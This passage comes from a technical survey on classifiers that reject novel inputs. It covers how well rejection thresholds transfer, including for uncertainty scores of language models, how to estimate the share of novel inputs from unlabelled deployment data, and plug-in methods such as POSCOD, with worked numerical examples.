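Rule A rejects 21% of inputs when a quarter of them are novel and 54% when three quarters are. Comparing the two cases at a rejection rate of 40% would require a lower threshold in the first case and a higher one in the second. The results would then describe two other rules and would not show the increase in rejections that a designer who kept rule A would see.

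The test gives some evidence that a good way of ranking inputs can still work after a large change in the share of novel inputs, even if the threshold has to change. Several methods learned their scores from a mixture in which 90% of the images were novel, and the best method was still usually the same at both shares.

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) studied rejection when ordinary, novel and shifted inputs arrive together, but left the choice of calibration set and threshold to future work. They pointed out that multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by the same positive number does not change its answers, but changes the softmax probabilities and can change which inputs the system rejects first. One of their proposed scores, the gap between the two highest raw outputs, keeps the inputs in the same order after such scaling. A fixed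 threshold would still fail, because doubling the outputs doubles every gap.

*Know When to Abstain*, from 2025, also combines results over all rejection rates. With a CLIP-type image model, its best score gave an average error rate of 4.0% on accepted ImageNet photographs. When the test set also included artificially corrupted versions, the average rose to 11.3%. A fixed threshold might have avoided part of this increase by rejecting more of the corrupted pictures, but we can't tell from this measure.

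Face recognition researchers have tested fixed thresholds more directly. In the *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition to find and identify faces when some people are not on the list, the organisers chose thresholds on validation data and applied them to the test data. False alarm rates hardly changed for some methods but changed a great deal for others. Such tests are still not standard. *SmoothOperator* (2026), which deals with unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones, leaves out a measure with a preset threshold because that measure requires a substitute set of unknown images, often from another data set. A designer who wants to tune on novel inputs before deployment needs such a substitute too.

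### Language models and agents

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested more directly whether thresholds transfer, using 19 scores meant to detect wrong answers from language models. They set thresholds on 500 questions and applied them to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. The 500 questions came from TriviaQA itself, another collection of factual questions, or a set of school mathematics problems.

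A designer might set a target of flagging 80% of wrong answers. The researchers set a threshold for every target between 0 and 100%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and measured how far the fraction actually flagged was from the target. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, for five of the scores with the model Llama-3-8B.

| Score | Tuned on TriviaQA | Tuned on other factual questions | Tuned on mathematics |
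|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Variety of meanings among several sampled answers | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Model's judgement of whether its answer is true | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Internal activations for several answers | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |
| Confidence the model states as a number | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

The third and fourth scores were almost as accurate as the first two when the tuning and test questions came from the same collection, so a designer who tested only on that collection would not have noticed the problem. Stated confidence did poorly even there. One likely reason is that models tend to state only a few different numbers, so no threshold can get close to some of the targets.

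Only four of the 19 scores, two of them variants of the same method, had gaps below 10 points in every test. The results also depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap for average word probability did not widen when the tuning data changed from TriviaQA to mathematics (5.5 points and 4.9 points). The same change raised the gap for a score that relies on a small trained network from 4.8 to 28.9 points.

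These gaps arise because the scores of wrong answers must have changed from one collection to another. A change in the share of wrong answers cannot explain them, because the measure is the fraction of wrong answers that the threshold catches. A designer who wanted to limit the error rate among accepted answers would also have to account for changes in that share. Bakman and colleagues conclude that the tuning questions should resemble those in use, which is hard to arrange for an assistant that people can ask about anything.

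Another approach is to correct the confidence itself, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the correction held on every data set, a threshold would mean the same thing on each. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests such corrections across languages, kinds of mathematics problem and sets of questions. Changing the data voids the method's statistical guarantee, but one version still had the lowest average calibration error in all three tests among the methods that need only one generated answer. Another version, based on word probabilities, did well on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when moved between kinds of mathematics problem.

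An agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, may have to decide at each step whether to ask for help. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains rules for when an agent should consult a stronger model, based on the stage of the task and the evidence so far instead of a confidence threshold. The researchers trained three rules on each of three benchmarks: software repair, command-line work, and a third called τ². When an agent is reasoning about a problem, has seen no errors and has not yet asked for help, it consults the stronger model under all three software rules, none of the command-line rules, and two of the three τ² rules. Rules trained on the same benchmark often disagree too, so some of the variation comes from chance in training. The comparison does not measure how much worse an agent would do with a rule from another benchmark.

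In *YRC-Bench* (2025), a weaker agent can hand control to an expert, and the test tasks differ from the training tasks. The benchmark treats predicting how well a rule for handing over control will do on the new tasks as a separate problem, because a good result on the training tasks is not enough. *TubeDAgger* (2025) studies learners that call on an expert while practising simulated movement tasks. It tries several thresholds in each environment and reports the final performance for the best one, so its main results assume a threshold already suited to the environment.

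## Estimating the share from unlabelled inputs

To adapt a rule to a particular deployment, a designer needs some idea of π, the share of novel inputs there. Comparing an unlabelled deployment sample with a calibration set can bound π. This is mixture proportion estimation, which means estimating the weight of one component of a mixture from a sample of the mixture and a sample of that component. Here the component is the known inputs, and its weight is 1 − π.

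### A limit from counting

Suppose that 60% of known inputs fall in some region, such as the inputs with a novelty score below a certain value, but only 51% of deployed inputs do. Known inputs contribute 0.60 × (1 − π) to the region's share of the stream, and novel inputs can only add to that. Therefore

0.60 × (1 − π) ≤ 0.51.

The known share is at most 0.51/0.60 = 85%, so at least 15% of the inputs are novel. The novel share is exactly 15% if no novel inputs fall in the region, and about 26% if a quarter of them do.

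Both percentages come from samples, so the limit has a margin of error. A fraction p observed among n inputs has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)). With 1,000 inputs in each sample, this is √(0.40/600) = 2.6% for the calibration set and √(0.49/510) = 3.1% for the deployment sample. The ratio of the two percentages then has a relative standard error of √(0.026² + 0.031²) = 4.0%, which is 3.4 percentage points on a known share of 85%. The 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 78% to 92%, so the lower limit on π could be from 8% to 22%. If a person can tell known and novel inputs apart, labelling about 110 random deployment inputs by hand gives the same precision.

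The range is about as wide when novel inputs are rare. If the true share is 2% and none of the novel inputs fall in the region, the estimate is 2% give or take 7 points, which is too wide a range to show that any inputs are novel. Narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 50,000 inputs in each sample. Enlarging only the deployment sample would not be enough, because the 1,000 calibration inputs alone leave a margin of about 5 points.

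A larger region gives a more precise estimate, but novel inputs are more likely to fall in it. The inputs that a rejection rule accepts form such a region, so rules A and B can serve as examples. The table assumes a true share of 10% and 1,000 inputs in each sample.

| Region | Known inputs in it | Deployed inputs in it | Estimate of π | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by rule A | 95% | 88.5% | 6.8% | 4.4–9.3% |
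| Accepted by rule B | 70% | 64.0% | 8.6% | 2.9–14.2% |

Rule A gives a narrower range than rule B, but the range excludes the true share because 30% of novel inputs fall in rule A's region. Only 10% fall in rule B's region, so its estimate is closer on average.

Looking for a small region with no novel inputs by choosing the one with the lowest ratio can overestimate the share of novel inputs, because that ratio may be low partly by chance. Suppose there are no novel inputs, and the designer divides the known inputs into 20 regions that each hold 5% of them. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the lowest of the 20 ratios would typically be around 0.7, so the designer would estimate that 30% of the inputs are novel.

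### What unlimited data would show

Larger samples remove this kind of error but may still not determine the novel share π, as Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) explain in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. A stream that is 85% known and 15% novel could equally be 75% known and 25% novel, if some of the novel inputs follow exactly the same distribution as known ones. Even "100% novel" fits the same data. The data therefore determine only the smallest possible π.

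The density ratio g(x) shows how far this smallest value can be from the truth. Dividing the deployment distribution by p_I(x) gives

p(x) / p_I(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x).

The largest possible known share is the lowest value of this ratio. If g_min is the lowest value of g(x) among known inputs, the smallest possible share of novel inputs is

π_min = π · (1 − g_min).

This equals the true share only if g_min is zero, which means that some region contains known inputs but practically no novel ones. This condition is usually called irreducibility, meaning that the novel distribution cannot be written as a mixture that includes the known one. The two distributions may still overlap outside that region.

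Jain, White and colleagues (2016) proved in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that any share of known inputs above zero, up to a maximum, fits the data. They also worked out the error when irreducibility fails. If 30% of the novel distribution duplicates the known one, a true novel share of 20% looks like 14%, however many inputs the designer collects.

The condition can fail even when the two distributions look quite different. Suppose that the scores of known inputs follow a bell curve, and those of novel inputs follow one with the same centre but twice the width. The ratio of the novel curve to the known one is lowest at the centre, where it is 0.5, so g_min is 0.5 and the estimate misses half of the novel inputs. If the curves instead have the same width but different centres, g(x) approaches zero in one tail and the condition holds, but few inputs may fall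 in that tail. With centres one standard deviation apart, only about 23 of 1,000 known inputs lie more than two standard deviations from the centre of the known curve on the side away from the novel inputs.

The novel inputs that go uncounted resemble known ones, and a rejector is also most likely to accept them. This makes a low estimate of π more harmful. When 10% of inputs are novel, 7.3% of the inputs that rule A accepts are faults. A designer could calculate this fraction from an estimate of π, rule A's results on the calibration set, and the 88.5% of deployed inputs that it accepts. With the estimate of 8.6% from rule B's region, the result is 1 − 0.914 × 0.95 × 0.96 / 0.885, or only 5.8%.

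Blanchard and colleagues also proved that the data can provide a guaranteed lower limit on π but, in general, no useful upper limit, because novel inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from known ones. A designer can establish that some novel inputs are present but can never rule them out. The lower end of the intervals used to compare rules by worst-case regret can therefore come from the data, but the upper end has to come from an assumption or other knowledge.

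The guaranteed lower limit can also be weak. For the 60% and 51% region, chosen in advance, with 1,000 inputs per sample, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 4.3 points in each percentage at 95% confidence overall. The lower limit is therefore 1 − (0.51 + 0.043)/(0.60 − 0.043), or just under 1%. With 10,000 inputs per sample, it rises to about 11%.

### Finding a good region

Images and text have too many dimensions for a designer to try regions directly. Most methods therefore start by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployed ones, and use its output as a score. Jain and colleagues proved that the ideal score leaves the largest possible known share unchanged, and that any other score can only raise it. Sampling error aside, a poor second classifier can therefore only lower the estimate of π. Some algorithms for learning a combined rejector include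 such an estimate as a step.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, introduced best-bin estimation, which automates the search for a region:

1. Split both samples in two, and train the second classifier on one half of each.
2. Score the other halves, with higher scores for inputs that look more like known ones.
3. For each threshold, calculate the fraction of deployed inputs above it, divided by the fraction of known inputs above it.
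4. Add a penalty for sampling error, which is larger when fewer known inputs lie above the threshold.
5. Choose the threshold with the lowest total, and use its ratio, without the penalty, as the known share.

If q is the fraction of known inputs above the threshold and n_u and n_p are the numbers of deployed and known inputs, the penalty is approximately

(1/q) · [√(log(4/δ) / (2n_u)) + √(log(4/δ) / (2n_p))],

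where δ is a small number that sets the confidence level. The published version makes the penalty slightly larger, to allow a proof.

The size of the penalty can change which region the method chooses. For the regions of rules A and B, with δ = 0.1, 1,000 inputs in each sample and a true share of 10%, the totals are 0.932 + 0.090 = 1.022 for A and 0.914 + 0.123 = 1.037 for B. The method chooses A's region, which has the smaller total, and estimates π as 6.8%. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the penalties shrink to 0.029 and 0.039. B's region then has the smaller total, so the method chooses it and the estimate rises to 8.6%.

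The method assumes that a reasonable fraction of known inputs, and no novel ones, lie above some threshold. The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size. If a few novel inputs lie above the threshold, the estimate of the known share is too high by π times the fraction of novel inputs above it, divided by q. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses best-bin estimation, though its training method can work with other estimators.

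A large neural network can make the score unreliable by memorising which known inputs in its training data came from the deployment sample and giving them low scores. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues alternate between estimating and training. If the current estimate of the known share is 85%, they remove the 85% of deployed inputs that look most like known ones, train on the remaining data for one round, and estimate again.

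### Two other estimators

*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) presents a method that uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and does not need a second classifier. With a kernel, one can represent a whole sample as a single point in a space of very many dimensions and combine distributions by adding and subtracting such points.

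For each candidate value of π, the method subtracts the known inputs from the deployed ones:

[deployed − (1 − π) · known] / π.

If the candidate share is correct, the remainder is the novel distribution. If it is too low, the subtraction removes too much and leaves negative amounts of some inputs. The method therefore measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest valid distribution over the observed inputs. This distance stays close to zero while the candidate is too high and starts to grow once the candidate falls below the smallest possible share. In practice, the method uses the point where the slope of the distance becomes steep, because sampling error makes the distance itself unreliable.

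Their proof that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size assumes a version of irreducibility. Some function that the kernel can represent must be close to its minimum for novel inputs, on average, and clearly higher for known ones. The guarantee needs roughly a hundred times as many inputs when the share is a tenth as large.

For convenience, the researchers search for 1/π only between 1 and 10, so their algorithm cannot return a share below 10%. A designer who expects few novel inputs would have to widen the search.

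Jain and colleagues' method, AlphaMax, uses the fact that every share of known inputs within some interval fits the data equally well. It first reduces each input to one score and divides the scores into bins. For each candidate share from 1% to 99%, it calculates what fraction of each bin to attribute to known inputs so that the total matches the candidate and the two samples are as probable as possible. The curve of this probability against the candidate share should be flat up to the largest possible share of known inputs and then fall. AlphaMax smooths the curve and takes the point where the slope changes most sharply as its estimate. If a designer inspects the curve and sees no clear corner, the estimate is probably unreliable.

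*A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) also reduces each input to a classifier's score, but then applies methods from multiple testing, the field Storey's estimate belongs to.

### How large the errors are

Most tests of these methods use a much larger share of novel inputs than a deployed classifier is likely to receive. Garg and colleagues set it at 50% in their main comparison, where one class or group of classes served as the known inputs and the other as the novel ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

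| Task | Best-bin, alternating | Best-bin alone | AlphaMax | Kernel embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 0.8 | 1.1 | 7.0 | not tested |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes and the other five | 2.6 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| Photographs of dogs and cats | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 33.1 |

The errors are largest for dogs and cats, which look the most alike. The alternating version did best in all four rows, even though the researchers helped the methods in the next two columns by using true labels to decide when to stop training. The photograph results come from a type of network suited to images. The alternating version's advantage depends on the classifier. With a simpler network on the CIFAR-10 classes, its error was 22.5 points, against 17.7 for best-bin alone.

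Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two versions of their method on smaller samples. As the total number of inputs rose from 400 to 3,200, the average error of one version fell from 3.2 to 1.2 points on simulated waveforms and from 16.0 to 3.3 points on blocks of page layout. The other version was slightly worse on the waveforms but better on the page layouts, where its error fell from 9.8 to 2.0 points. On descriptions of mushrooms, the two versions still had errors of 6.7 and 3.9 points with 3,200 inputs, compared with 2.3 for AlphaMax.

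Jain and colleagues provide the most useful evidence about small shares. In one of their simulations, 5% of 10,000 deployed inputs were novel, and known and novel inputs followed bell curves of equal width. They compared AlphaMax with taking the lowest ratio of the two estimated densities. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | AlphaMax, 100 known inputs | AlphaMax, 1,000 known inputs | Lowest ratio, 1,000 known inputs |
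|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 11.9 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 5.0 | 38.0 |
| 4 | 17.1 | 1.5 | 37.2 |

Always answering "no novel inputs" would give an error of 5 points. AlphaMax clearly beat that only when it had 1,000 known inputs and the curves were well separated. The lowest ratio was far too sensitive to chance, as in the example with 20 regions.

AlphaMax had a lower average error than two established methods on ten of twelve real data sets, but the novel share across the twelve was between 43% and 91%. A simple method based on cumulative distributions beat AlphaMax by a statistically significant margin on five of the twelve. No estimator is reliably best, so it seems sensible to try at least two and to distrust a small estimate if they disagree.

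### When no region is free of novel inputs

If irreducibility fails, the designer needs another assumption. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) assumes that two features are independent within a class. For estimating π from a calibration set, that class is the novel inputs, so knowing one feature of a novel input must give no information about the other.

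Suppose that each input either has or lacks each of two features, and that 20% of deployed inputs are novel.

| Features present | Known inputs | Novel inputs | Deployed inputs | Deployed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 36% | 39.2% | 0.98 |
| Only the first | 10% | 24% | 12.8% | 1.28 |
| Only the second | 10% | 24% | 12.8% | 1.28 |
| Neither | 40% | 16% | 35.2% | 0.88 |

The lowest ratio is 0.88, so comparing regions gives a share of 12%, even with unlimited data. For each candidate share, the new method subtracts the known inputs and checks whether the features are independent in the remainder. At a candidate share of 12%, each feature occurs in 67% of the remainder, so independent features would occur together in 44%, but these do in only 33%. At 20%, each occurs in 60% and both in 36%, which is exactly 0.6 × 0.6, so the method correctly estimates the share as 20%.

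Assumptions about inputs that nobody has identified are hard to justify. Hirose and colleagues developed a statistical test of independence that works on unlabelled samples, but when the share is unknown, the test has to use an estimate of it. They also extended the method to features that are independent only after accounting for other features.

Two earlier methods try to do without irreducibility. A 2022 method by Yao and colleagues reduces the error but does not converge to the true share. A 2023 method by Zhu and colleagues requires the maximum probability, across all inputs, that an input is known, which is usually unavailable. A designer may be able to estimate this probability by having a person label a few inputs, sampled only from the region with the lowest ratio. In the example, about 91% of the deployed inputs with neither feature are known, and multiplying the estimated known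 share of 88% by 0.91 gives the correct value, 80%.

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the mathematical form of the density ratio. Models of this kind usually make the logarithm of the ratio a simple function of the features, such as a weighted sum. Mixing some known inputs into the novel distribution would then give a ratio of the wrong form, which rules out the alternative descriptions of the data. The method allows known and novel inputs to overlap and provides confidence intervals for the share of each class. These intervals depend on the assumed form being right, so they do not contradict Blanchard and colleagues' proof that no general upper limit exists.

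### A change in the known classes

All the estimates so far assume that known inputs have the same distribution in deployment as in the calibration set. If the mix of known classes changes, the estimate of π can be too high, and even the lower limit is no longer valid.

Suppose that the calibration set is half lions and half tigers, and that 90% of lions but only 30% of tigers fall in the chosen region. The region then holds 60% of the calibration set. If lions make up only 35% of the animals in deployment, the region holds 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 51% of deployed inputs. The calculation gives π = 15%, although every animal is a lion or a tiger and the true share of novel inputs is zero.

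A better search for regions makes this error worse. A region that contains only lions has a ratio of 0.35/0.50 = 0.7, which gives an estimated novel share of 30%. If lions disappear, the ratio is zero and the method estimates that every input is novel.

The frequencies of the classifier's answers may not reveal that some inputs are novel. If a lion-or-tiger classifier labels every lion and tiger correctly but labels every leopard "tiger", its answers are 35% "lion" and 65% "tiger" for a stream of 35% lions and 65% tigers. They are the same for a stream of 35% lions, 35% tigers and 30% leopards.

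*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) covers the case where the proportions of the known classes change and a novel class appears, but the inputs within each known class look the same as before. One approach is to estimate the share of each known class separately and treat whatever is left as novel. In a region of the input space with only typical tigers, the fraction of deployed inputs is 1.3 times that in the calibration set if the stream is 65% tigers, but 0.7 times if it is 35% tigers and the rest of the non-lions are leopards, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

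With many classes, small errors add up. Each class's estimate tends to be too high, for the same reason that the overall known share does. If a classifier has 100 classes and each estimate is 0.1 points too high, the estimated novel share is 10 points too low. The 2022 paper reports that this approach grossly underestimates the novel share, and proposes a method called PULSE instead. Its main steps are:

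1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes.
2. Estimate how common the known classes are relative to one another in deployment.
3. Resample the calibration data to match those proportions.
4. Compare the resampled data with the deployment sample as a whole, using best-bin estimation and the related training method.

In the first example, the resampled calibration set is 35% lions and 65% tigers. Like the deployment sample, it has 51% of its inputs in the region, so the estimated novel share is zero. Because the second step uses only relative proportions, overestimating every class by the same factor has no effect.

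The paper gives two conditions, either of which is enough to determine the novel share. The first is that each known class has a region where no other class, known or novel, occurs. The second is that novel inputs never occur where known ones do, and no known class looks like a combination of the others. Finding a region without novel inputs is not always enough, because two such regions can lead to different answers.

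PULSE estimated the novel share better than the alternatives across seven data sets of images, text, cells and medical pictures. The tests were adapted from existing data sets, so the assumption that each class looks the same as it did in training probably held much better than it would in practice. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, every class may look different. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that conditions that are sufficient when only the class mix changes are not sufficient when known inputs change in other ways. Without further assumptions, a rise in the estimate may be due to a new kind of input or only to a change in how familiar inputs look.

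### Choosing a window when the share drifts

The share of novel inputs may change while the designer is collecting the deployment sample. An estimate from the last month's inputs reflects the average share over that month, which may differ from today's share. A shorter window is more current but contains fewer inputs.

Suppose the system receives 1,000 inputs a day, the share of novel inputs rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, and the designer uses the region from the 60% and 51% example. The average input in a window of W days is W/2 days old, so the estimate lags behind the current share by 0.1 × W points. The standard error from the deployment sample is about 2.6 points for one day and falls to 2.6/√W for W days.

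| Window | Lag | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 30 days | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. If the share drifts by v points a day and the one-day standard error is s, the window length W that minimizes the combined error satisfies W³ = 2s²/v², which gives about seven days here. The best window shrinks more slowly than the drift speeds up, and is a quarter as long when the drift is eight times as fast.

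The designer doesn't know v either, but can estimate it by comparing successive windows. The calibration set adds a standard error of about 2.2 points to each estimate of the share, whatever the window. Every window uses the same calibration set, so most of this error cancels when windows are compared, and changes in the share are easier to measure than its level.

Detecting a sudden jump in the share of novel inputs requires a short window. If the share goes from 2% to 20% overnight, a 30-day window gives an estimate of only about 4% three days later. But if none of the novel inputs fall in the region, the fraction of deployed inputs there drops from 58.8% to 48% on the first day, which is about seven times the standard error of a daily count. A designer can use a long window to set the rule and a daily count to detect when the long-window estimate is out of date. After a sudden drop, someone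 should look at some of the new inputs before changing the rule, since a new camera or a different mix of known classes could also cause the drop.

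## Building the combined rule from unlabelled deployment data

Besides an estimate of π, the share of novel inputs, the combined rule needs the conditional risk r(x) and the density ratio g(x) for each input. The designer can estimate r(x) from the classifier's probabilities. But g(x) compares the known distribution with a novel one, and the designer has no labelled examples of novel inputs. Many novelty detectors avoid this problem by learning from known inputs alone.

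### Why known inputs are not enough

Suppose that known inputs fall into 20 equally common groups, that the classifier is equally accurate in all of them, and that the novel inputs look exactly like the known inputs of one group. A designer who wants to accept 95% of known inputs can reject one group. Rejecting the group that the novel inputs look like reduces the novel acceptance rate ρ to 0.

But the known inputs are the same whichever group the novel ones resemble, so an algorithm that learns only from known inputs cannot identify that group. Averaged over the 20 possible groups, it accepts at least 95% of novel inputs, and a million more known inputs would not help. If 10% of deployed inputs are novel, an unlabelled sample of 1,000 deployed inputs is enough to identify the group, because that group makes up 14.5% of the sample and every other group makes up 4.5%.

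In 2024, Franc and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for their weighted goal, J = (1 − α) · selective risk + α · ρ, with a minimum known acceptance rate φ_min. Their definition of success is a version of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any tolerance η and failure probability δ, however small, some number of labelled known inputs must be enough for the algorithm to find a rule with

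J(rule) ≤ J(best rule) + η and φ ≥ φ_min − η

with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must be enough for every known distribution, every novel distribution and every share. They proved that no algorithm can do this using only known inputs, unless it has just one rejector to choose from.

The proof builds on Fang and colleagues (2022), who showed that no algorithm can always come close to the best rule for novelty detection with a fixed loss for each outcome. For a suitable choice of share and losses, that problem has the same best rule as the weighted goal. An algorithm that always came close to the best rule for the weighted goal would therefore also do so for the problem with fixed losses, which contradicts their result.

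### What the theorem leaves open

A designer can control the known acceptance rate φ despite the theorem, since known inputs are enough to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them. The theorem does not apply if the designer can rule out some novel distributions in advance.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which assumptions are enough for an algorithm to learn to detect novel inputs from known ones alone. It doesn't consider the classifier's errors. The table shows when such learning is possible.

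| Assumption | Learnable from known inputs? |
|---|---|
| Known and novel inputs never overlap | No |
| A gap of at least a fixed size separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes |
| They never overlap, and known inputs fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the known distribution has a density | Yes |

"Yes" here means only that the algorithm eventually stops and returns a good rule, and the number of inputs it needs may depend on the distribution. For the gap and the smooth density, a fixed number is enough if the known inputs also lie within a region of limited width.

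The basic method accepts an input only if it could not be novel under any distribution that fits the assumption and the data. For example, if the gap between known and novel inputs is at least one unit wide, the system accepts inputs within one unit of a known example. These neighbourhoods never include a novel input, and with enough examples they cover nearly all known inputs.

All three positive results require that known and novel inputs never overlap. Then g(x) is zero wherever known inputs occur, and the best rule applies Chow's rule there and rejects everything else, whatever the share of novel inputs. The results therefore help little with near novelty, where g(x) has intermediate values and the share matters most.

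The theorem also allows a rule learned from known inputs to work well in a particular case. Narasimhan and colleagues tested such a rule, their black-box estimator. It uses the weighted sum of r(x) and g(x), but replaces g(x) with the reciprocal of an existing score that is higher for inputs that look more like known ones. In one version, the score was the total size of the network's internal features (their L1 norm).

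This version had a lower loss than the softmax score on all five sets of novel images in their main test when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, but a higher loss on all eight sets when it was trained on ImageNet. The researchers acknowledge that their rules are only as good as the estimate of the density ratio, and often do worse than SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's method, when that estimate is poor. A designer with only known inputs could not have known which result to expect.

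### POSCOD, step by step

POSCOD stands for "plugin estimate of the optimal SCOD strategy". A plug-in estimate is one that takes the formula for the best rule and replaces its unknown quantities with estimates. The algorithm needs labelled known inputs and an unlabelled deployment sample:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way and use its probabilities to estimate r(x). With 0/1 loss, the estimate is one minus the largest softmax probability.
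2. Pool the known and deployed inputs, and train a second model to estimate q(x), the probability that x came from the deployment sample.
3. Use a corrected sigmoid as the last step of this model, to allow for the known inputs in the deployment sample.
4. Calculate π from the correction, and then g(x).
5. Add the weighted g(x) to r(x), and set the threshold so that the system accepts the required fraction φ_min of known inputs.

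The formula for g(x) follows from Bayes' rule. Let u be the fraction of the pool that comes from the deployment sample. Deployed inputs occur at x with density u · p(x) and inputs from the known sample with density (1 − u) · p_I(x), so the odds that x was deployed are

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = [u / (1 − u)] · p(x) / p_I(x).

As shown earlier, p(x) / p_I(x) equals (1 − π) + π · g(x), so

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = [u / (1 − u)] · [(1 − π) + π · g(x)].

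Solving for g(x) gives

g(x) = [(1 − u) / (uπ)] · q(x) / (1 − q(x)) − (1 − π) / π.

Since g(x) is never negative, the odds can't fall below a = u(1 − π)/(1 − u). With two samples of equal size and a novel share of 10%, this minimum is 0.9. Even an input that cannot be novel then has a 47% chance of having come from the deployment sample, because most deployed inputs are known.

An ordinary sigmoid does not have this minimum. It sets the odds to exp(t), where t is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, so the odds can be arbitrarily close to zero. Franc and colleagues set them to a + exp(t) instead, and learn a along with the weights. The share of novel inputs in the sample is then

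π = 1 − a · (1 − u) / u.

Subtracting a from the odds leaves exp(t), so g(x) = exp(t) · (1 − u)/(uπ). This form is exact if the features of known and novel inputs follow bell curves with different centres but the same shape, because the logarithm of g(x) is then a weighted sum of the features. The researchers do not require this, but they advise checking how well the model fits the data. Like other ways of estimating π, the method needs some known inputs to fall where novel ones almost never do.

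In the final score, POSCOD leaves out the constant (1 − π)/π. This lowers or raises every score by the same amount, so the threshold can absorb it. The score is

r(x) + [α · φ_min / (1 − α)] · [(1 − u) / (uπ)] · q(x) / (1 − q(x)).

The estimate of π now affects only the weight on novelty. If the estimate is half the true share, the weight is twice what the designer intended, as if the designer had chosen an α of 0.67 instead of 0.5. The rule also stays correct if the share changes after the designer collects the sample, because the goal does not depend on π.

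The published algorithm sets the threshold on the known inputs it also uses for training. A separate calibration set is safer because networks tend to give their training inputs unusually good scores. A threshold based on those scores would probably reject too many known inputs outside the training set.

### Finding the share from certified inputs

The loss-based method of Narasimhan and colleagues also learns to tell known inputs from deployed ones, but finds π differently. Besides its class scores, the network has an extra output s(x), which should be high for known inputs. Training minimises the sum of three averages:

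- the usual classification loss on known inputs
- log(1 + exp(−s(x))) on known inputs
- log(1 + exp(s(x))) on deployed inputs

The last two terms are smallest when exp(s(x)) = p_I(x)/p(x). The sizes of the samples don't appear, because each term is an average over its own sample. Therefore

exp(−s(x)) = p(x) / p_I(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x).

To separate π from g(x), the method uses a third set of inputs, which the designer certifies as strictly known. No novel input could look like them, so g(x) is zero and exp(−s(x)) equals 1 − π. Averaging exp(−s(x)) over this set gives an estimate of 1 − π, and the density ratio is then

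g(x) = [exp(−s(x)) − (1 − π)] / π.

The designer can now choose losses for the combined rule, or search for the rule that best fits a rejection budget. For a budget, the researchers suggest assuming that the share of novel inputs in deployment is the same as in the sample.

The certified set must consist of known inputs that novel ones do not resemble. The paper suggests using either typical training examples or a random subset of the training data, and its experiments used random known images. But a random subset includes inputs that novel ones may resemble. In the example with 20 groups and a share of 10%, exp(−s(x)) is 0.9 in the 19 unaffected groups and 2.9 in the affected one. Its average over random known inputs is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the estimated share is zero and the formula for g(x) breaks down. Certified inputs from only the 19 unaffected groups would give the correct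 share.

More generally, with a random subset, the method counts only the novel inputs that fall where known inputs never occur. If half of the novel inputs fall there and the true share is 20%, the method estimates 10%. This underestimate matters little for far novelty, but for near novelty it can make the weight on g(x) much too large.

Franc and colleagues criticise earlier methods for using an ordinary sigmoid, which is correct only if every deployed input is novel. In their ImageNet tests, the corrected sigmoid lowered the weighted sum's loss on all five sets of novel images, for instance from 7.3 to 6.4 on SSB-Hard and from 5.2 to 4.2 on plants.

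Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2022) do not estimate π or g(x). Their goal, explained earlier, limits two rates on known inputs, so they can train a network to reject as many deployed inputs as possible within those limits. This removes one source of error, but the designer probably has to retrain the network after changing a limit. With POSCOD or the loss-based method, changing the goal only changes how the rule combines estimates the designer already has.

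A low share of novel inputs makes all three methods less precise. If φ is 95% and 10% of deployed inputs are novel, reducing ρ from 30% to 10% lowers the acceptance rate on deployed inputs only from 88.5% to 86.5%.

### Results with a half-novel sample

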